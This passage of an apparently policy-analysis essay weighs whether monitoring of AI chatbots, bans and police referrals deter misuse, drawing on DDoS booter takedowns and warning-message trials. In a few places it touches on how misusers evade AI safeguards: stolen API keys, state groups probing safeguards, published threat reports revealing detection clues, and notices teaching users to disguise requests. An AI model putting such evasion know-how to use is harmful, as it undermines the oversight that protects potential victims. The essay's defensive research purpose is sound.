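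The chance of arrest is the product of several other chances. If a company recognises 60% of frauds and refers 2% of those to the police, who arrest half of the people referred, the chance is 0.6%, which adds £300 to this fraudster's expected cost. A 60% chance of a ban adds another £30 if a new account costs £50 in money and time. Raising detection to 90% would add £165 to the total. Keeping detection at 60% but referring 20% of recognised frauds would add £2,700, just enough to make the fraudster switch to the downloadable model.

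These calculations use the fraudster's perceived chance of being caught, which may be badly wrong. Tyler (2024) concludes in *Perceptual Deterrence* that the perceived certainty of punishment influences people's behaviour more than any other factor, and notes that it often differs greatly from the real risk. A company could therefore catch twice as many misusers without deterring anyone if nobody hears about it.

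### What the research on crime supports

Nagin concludes that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. In Florida, for example, penalties rise sharply when a young person turns 18, but offending hardly changes at that age. California's law imposing sentences of 25 years or more for a third serious crime had a larger effect. Arrest rates were about 20% lower among people who already had two such convictions than among a similar group with one. However, the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

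The evidence that a higher chance of being caught deters crime comes mostly from changes in police presence. When German occupiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944, street robbery rose sharply, while fraud changed less. In a randomised experiment, doubling patrols at high-crime locations reduced calls about crime by 6% to 13%.

This is hard to apply to late detection. Nagin distinguishes between police who act as sentinels, whose visible presence discourages crime, and police who catch offenders afterwards. He considers the first role the main source of deterrence and finds only limited strong evidence that the second deters crime. Late detection resembles the second role, while a refusal or warning during the conversation is closer to the first. The evidence may be weak partly because faster responses and better investigations don't seem to catch many more offenders,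 so researchers have had little increase in the certainty of capture to study. An AI company that keeps complete records might be better at catching offenders than detectives who arrive after a burglary.

The penalty also has to be severe enough to matter. Nagin describes an experiment in which the threat of a short jail term persuaded many people to pay overdue fines. That suggests a modest penalty can work if it is nearly certain, but a ban that someone can get around in ten minutes may be too modest. Tyler is less enthusiastic about deterrence in general, and reports that researchers think it takes a lot of resources to improve compliance slightly.

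### Police action against DDoS-for-hire services

The best evidence from online crime concerns "booters", websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. These attacks flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Booters cost a few dollars a month and require little skill, and many of their customers are young gamers. Researchers can count the attacks using decoy machines that booters try to use as relays, so the counts don't depend on anyone getting caught.

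*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) modelled almost three years of weekly attack counts, allowing for seasonal variation and long-term growth. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied two later waves of takedowns using four attack datasets.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
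| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Takedown of Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 48 booters, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks |
| Police seize 11 booters, May 2023 | No clear effect | |

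Averaged over a year, even the FBI's operation in 2018 prevented only about 6% of attacks. A reduction of that size could still be worthwhile for an AI company. In the earlier worked example, late detection prevented 16% of the harm from 30-day projects. If publicity also reduced the number of attempts by 6%, the total prevented would rise to 21%.

Some of the effects in the table may be smaller than they look. Collier and colleagues looked for dips in the data and then matched them to events in the news. With so many events to choose from, some matches may be coincidences. They conclude that court cases have no consistent effect, despite the two large falls in the table. Attacks often decline around Christmas, so Vu and colleagues treat their estimate for December 2022 as an upper limit.

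Takedowns also remove the service, so a fall in attacks doesn't prove that fear of being caught deterred anyone. Of the 48 booters seized in December 2022, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. The returning booters had lost 80% to 90% of their visitors, but the number of attacks recovered anyway, perhaps because new booters took over the customers. All 11 booters seized in May 2023 returned. Vu and colleagues suggest that the first wave drove out the less committed people, leaving those who were harder to discourage.

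Other online markets have recovered too. Collier and colleagues cite research which found that Operation Onymous, a police action against drug markets on the dark web, reduced the number of active dealers for about two months. Another study they cite found that heavily publicised sentences seemed to increase those markets' revenue.

Displacement is not always complete, though. When PayPal closed accounts linked to vDOS, only 11% of the customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin. The closures inconvenienced customers but did not raise their risk of arrest. A ban might similarly stop many casual misusers who could find another model but wouldn't bother.

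### Warnings at the moment of decision

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling people who searched for booters that DDoS attacks were illegal. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on the United States kept rising. Growth in the UK resumed a few months after the adverts ended. Collier and colleagues doubt that this was deterrence in the classical sense. They think the adverts mainly corrected new users' belief that booters were harmless and effectively legal.

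Later ad campaigns did not repeat the success of the British one. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven campaigns in six European countries by comparing each country with similar ones that ran no adverts. Five campaigns had no statistically significant effect. Attacks fell by 36% during Portugal's campaign but rose by 30% during one in the Netherlands. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit, but they don't support relying on adverts alone. Moneva and Leukfeldt point out that British police had also been visiting potential offenders at home, which may explain the better result there.

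Randomised trials of warning messages are more encouraging. In *Effects of automated messages on internet users* (2022), 419 people tried to reach a fake website advertising "barely legal" pornography. Some saw no warning, and the rest saw one of four, including one that police could trace their IP address. Between 38% and 52% of those who saw a warning turned back, compared with about a quarter of those who didn't. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (2022), Prichard, Scanlan and Krone ran a similar trial with 528 people. Without a warning, 60% tried to enter the site. A written warning about the law reduced this to 43%, and adding an animation reduced it to 38%.

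These trials measured a single click on a site that seemed legal. They can't show whether people who turned back went elsewhere, or how a determined offender would react. Moneva and Leukfeldt summarise experiments on computer break-ins, in which warning banners did not reduce the number of break-ins but seemed to shorten them. Some of the intruders may have been automated programs, which a warning can't deter.

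A larger project tested warnings on people searching for child sexual abuse material. From March 2022, Pornhub's UK site showed a warning and a chatbot to anyone who used a banned search term. WIRED's *A Pornhub Chatbot Stopped Millions From Searching for Child Abuse Videos* reports 4.4 million warnings and a significant fall in such searches over the trial. *reThink Chatbot*, a presentation by lead evaluator Scanlan, reports that most of the sessions included only one banned search. That is consistent with deterrence, but people may also have stopped because they expected another search to fail. The presentation also reports that the effect weakened over time.

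For an AI company, the equivalent would be a notice, shown when a request is suspicious but not clearly harmful, that the company reviews such conversations and may close the account. The user would then know about later review before deciding whether to continue, which is when the evidence for deterrence is strongest.

### Who is likely to hold back

| User | What they probably know about monitoring | Cost of a ban | Cost of an arrest |
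|---|---|---|---|
| Curious novice | Little | Small | Very high |
| Profit-seeking criminal | A good deal | A business expense | High, but often unlikely |
| Person in crisis | Perhaps little, or not thinking about it | Loss of someone to talk to | Very high |
| Committed attacker | Varies | Delay | Failure of the plan |
| State group | A great deal | Delay and new accounts | Almost none at home |

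Novices are the easiest to deter because they have the most to lose and the least reason to continue. They may not realise that they need to hide. Only about 2% of visit sessions to the seized booters came through a public proxy or VPN, which hide the visitor's IP address. A letter from the police might frighten a teenager who has tried to make malware, and it would concern their parents.

Profit-seeking criminals are more likely to weigh the risks, as the theory assumes, but they may have little to lose. A criminal using a stolen AI key loses nothing of their own when the company cancels it. Arrest is a serious threat only where the police can reach the criminal. Collier and colleagues found that the Webstresser arrests had strong effects in the United States and much of Europe but no significant effect in Russia, which they link to Russia's approach to extradition.

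Deterrence theory doesn't apply well to people in crisis. The Minnesota House Research Department's *Deterrence Theory in Criminal Justice Policy* notes that planned crimes are easier to deter than those driven by addiction or sudden emotion. Someone in crisis may not be thinking about a review team when they type a threat. The 2026 arrests over messages to chatbots show that deterrence is incomplete, but nobody knows how many other people considered typing a threat and decided against it.

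A committed attacker who expects to die has no reason to fear a prison sentence. They may still fear being stopped before the attack, but that gives them a reason to hide their plans rather than abandon them. State groups can treat bans as routine. Anthropic says that sophisticated actors continuously test its safeguards, which suggests that bans have not deterred them. Public exposure may hurt a state group more than a ban does, since it can alert victims and force the group to replace its tools.

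Deterrence is therefore probably strongest against the people least able to cause a catastrophe. It can still help against more capable people by leaving investigators fewer cases to review.

### What publicity does

Publicity can change how people judge the risk of being caught. After seizing DigitalStress, a booter (DDoS-for-hire service), the National Crime Agency told its users, "We are watching you. Is it worth it?" The agency also ran fake booters that collected the details of anyone who registered, then publicly revealed that it had done so, according to The Record's *UK National Crime Agency reveals it ran fake DDoS-for-hire sites*. The agency wanted customers to doubt every such service. Police could try the same with fake "unrestricted" AI services, which would make it riskier for a banned user to look for a replacement.

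Vu and colleagues found that HackForums users had once dismissed the British police as too unskilled to catch them, but that five years later more users feared arrest. Greater fear on one forum was not enough to keep attacks down worldwide. The number of attacks recovered within weeks of the first wave, although some booter operators did leave the business.

Threat reports may deter misuse less, and deterrence may not be their main purpose. Anthropic says it hopes its September 2026 report will help other developers recognise similar misuse and give governments a clearer view of new threats. A criminal who reads it learns that even state-backed groups get caught, but also that someone used a stolen key for three weeks. Details about how investigators recognised an operation could show other misusers what to avoid. A company can reduce this problem by publishing what happened to the users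 but withholding the clues that exposed them.

People can react differently to news of an arrest. Vu and colleagues cite interviews and forum research on dark-web crackdowns, which found that some users said they had quit, while others had moved to other sites or changed how they worked. AI users could react in the same ways, and fear of a referral could also discourage some from seeking help.

One way to limit that harm is to offer confidential help alongside the warning. Suojellaan Lapsia's *Preventive Pathways* describes the Finnish child-protection organisation's 2025 experiment on Ahmia, a dark web search engine. Over 140 days, the site blocked more than three million searches for child abuse material and showed a link to anonymous help each time. About 12% of the warnings led to a click. The Pornhub chatbot drew 1,656 requests for information from 2.8 million displays, according to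 IWF's *reThink Chatbot evaluation*. That rate is much lower, but the two aren't directly comparable because clicking a link is easier than requesting information. Neither figure shows how many people stopped offending, but both suggest that some people will accept help when they are warned, especially if it is anonymous. An AI company that offers such a link should send people to an outside service and not keep a record of what they say there.

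### Measuring deterrence from AI monitoring

A company's own case numbers can't measure deterrence. If it catches 100 misusers in the month before a well-publicised arrest and 70 in the month after, some people may have given up, but others may have moved to a downloadable model or become harder to catch.

The booter and warning-message studies did not test the monitoring of AI conversations. A company may have run such a test without publishing it. In a fairly simple experiment, a company could randomly show half of the users who make borderline requests a notice about monitoring and the other half an ordinary refusal. It would then compare how many in each group made a clearly harmful request in the next 30 days. It should handle credible threats and dangerous requests the same way for both groups.

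Suppose 10% of users normally tried again and the notice reduced this to 8%. The company would need about 3,200 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a large provider could find that many quickly. If only one user in 10,000 normally tried again, detecting the same one-fifth reduction would take about 3.5 million borderline users in each group. Companies can therefore test whether notices deter common misuse, such as writing scams, but probably can't test whether they deter biological attacks.

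The main weakness is that the notice might teach people to disguise their requests. Reviewers could reduce this problem by reading random samples from both groups, without knowing who had seen the notice, instead of relying on the classifiers' flags. The company would also need to ask both groups how likely they thought they were to get caught. It would need to check, too, whether people who saw the notice became less willing to discuss distress or follow links to crisis services.

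Even this experiment would miss people who switched to another model. To include them, several providers could introduce the notices in different countries at different times, while researchers tracked an outcome that doesn't depend on the companies' records, such as reported fraud. This would resemble the comparison of British and American booter attacks. It could detect only a large effect, because AI-assisted fraud is only part of all fraud and many scammers target victims abroad.
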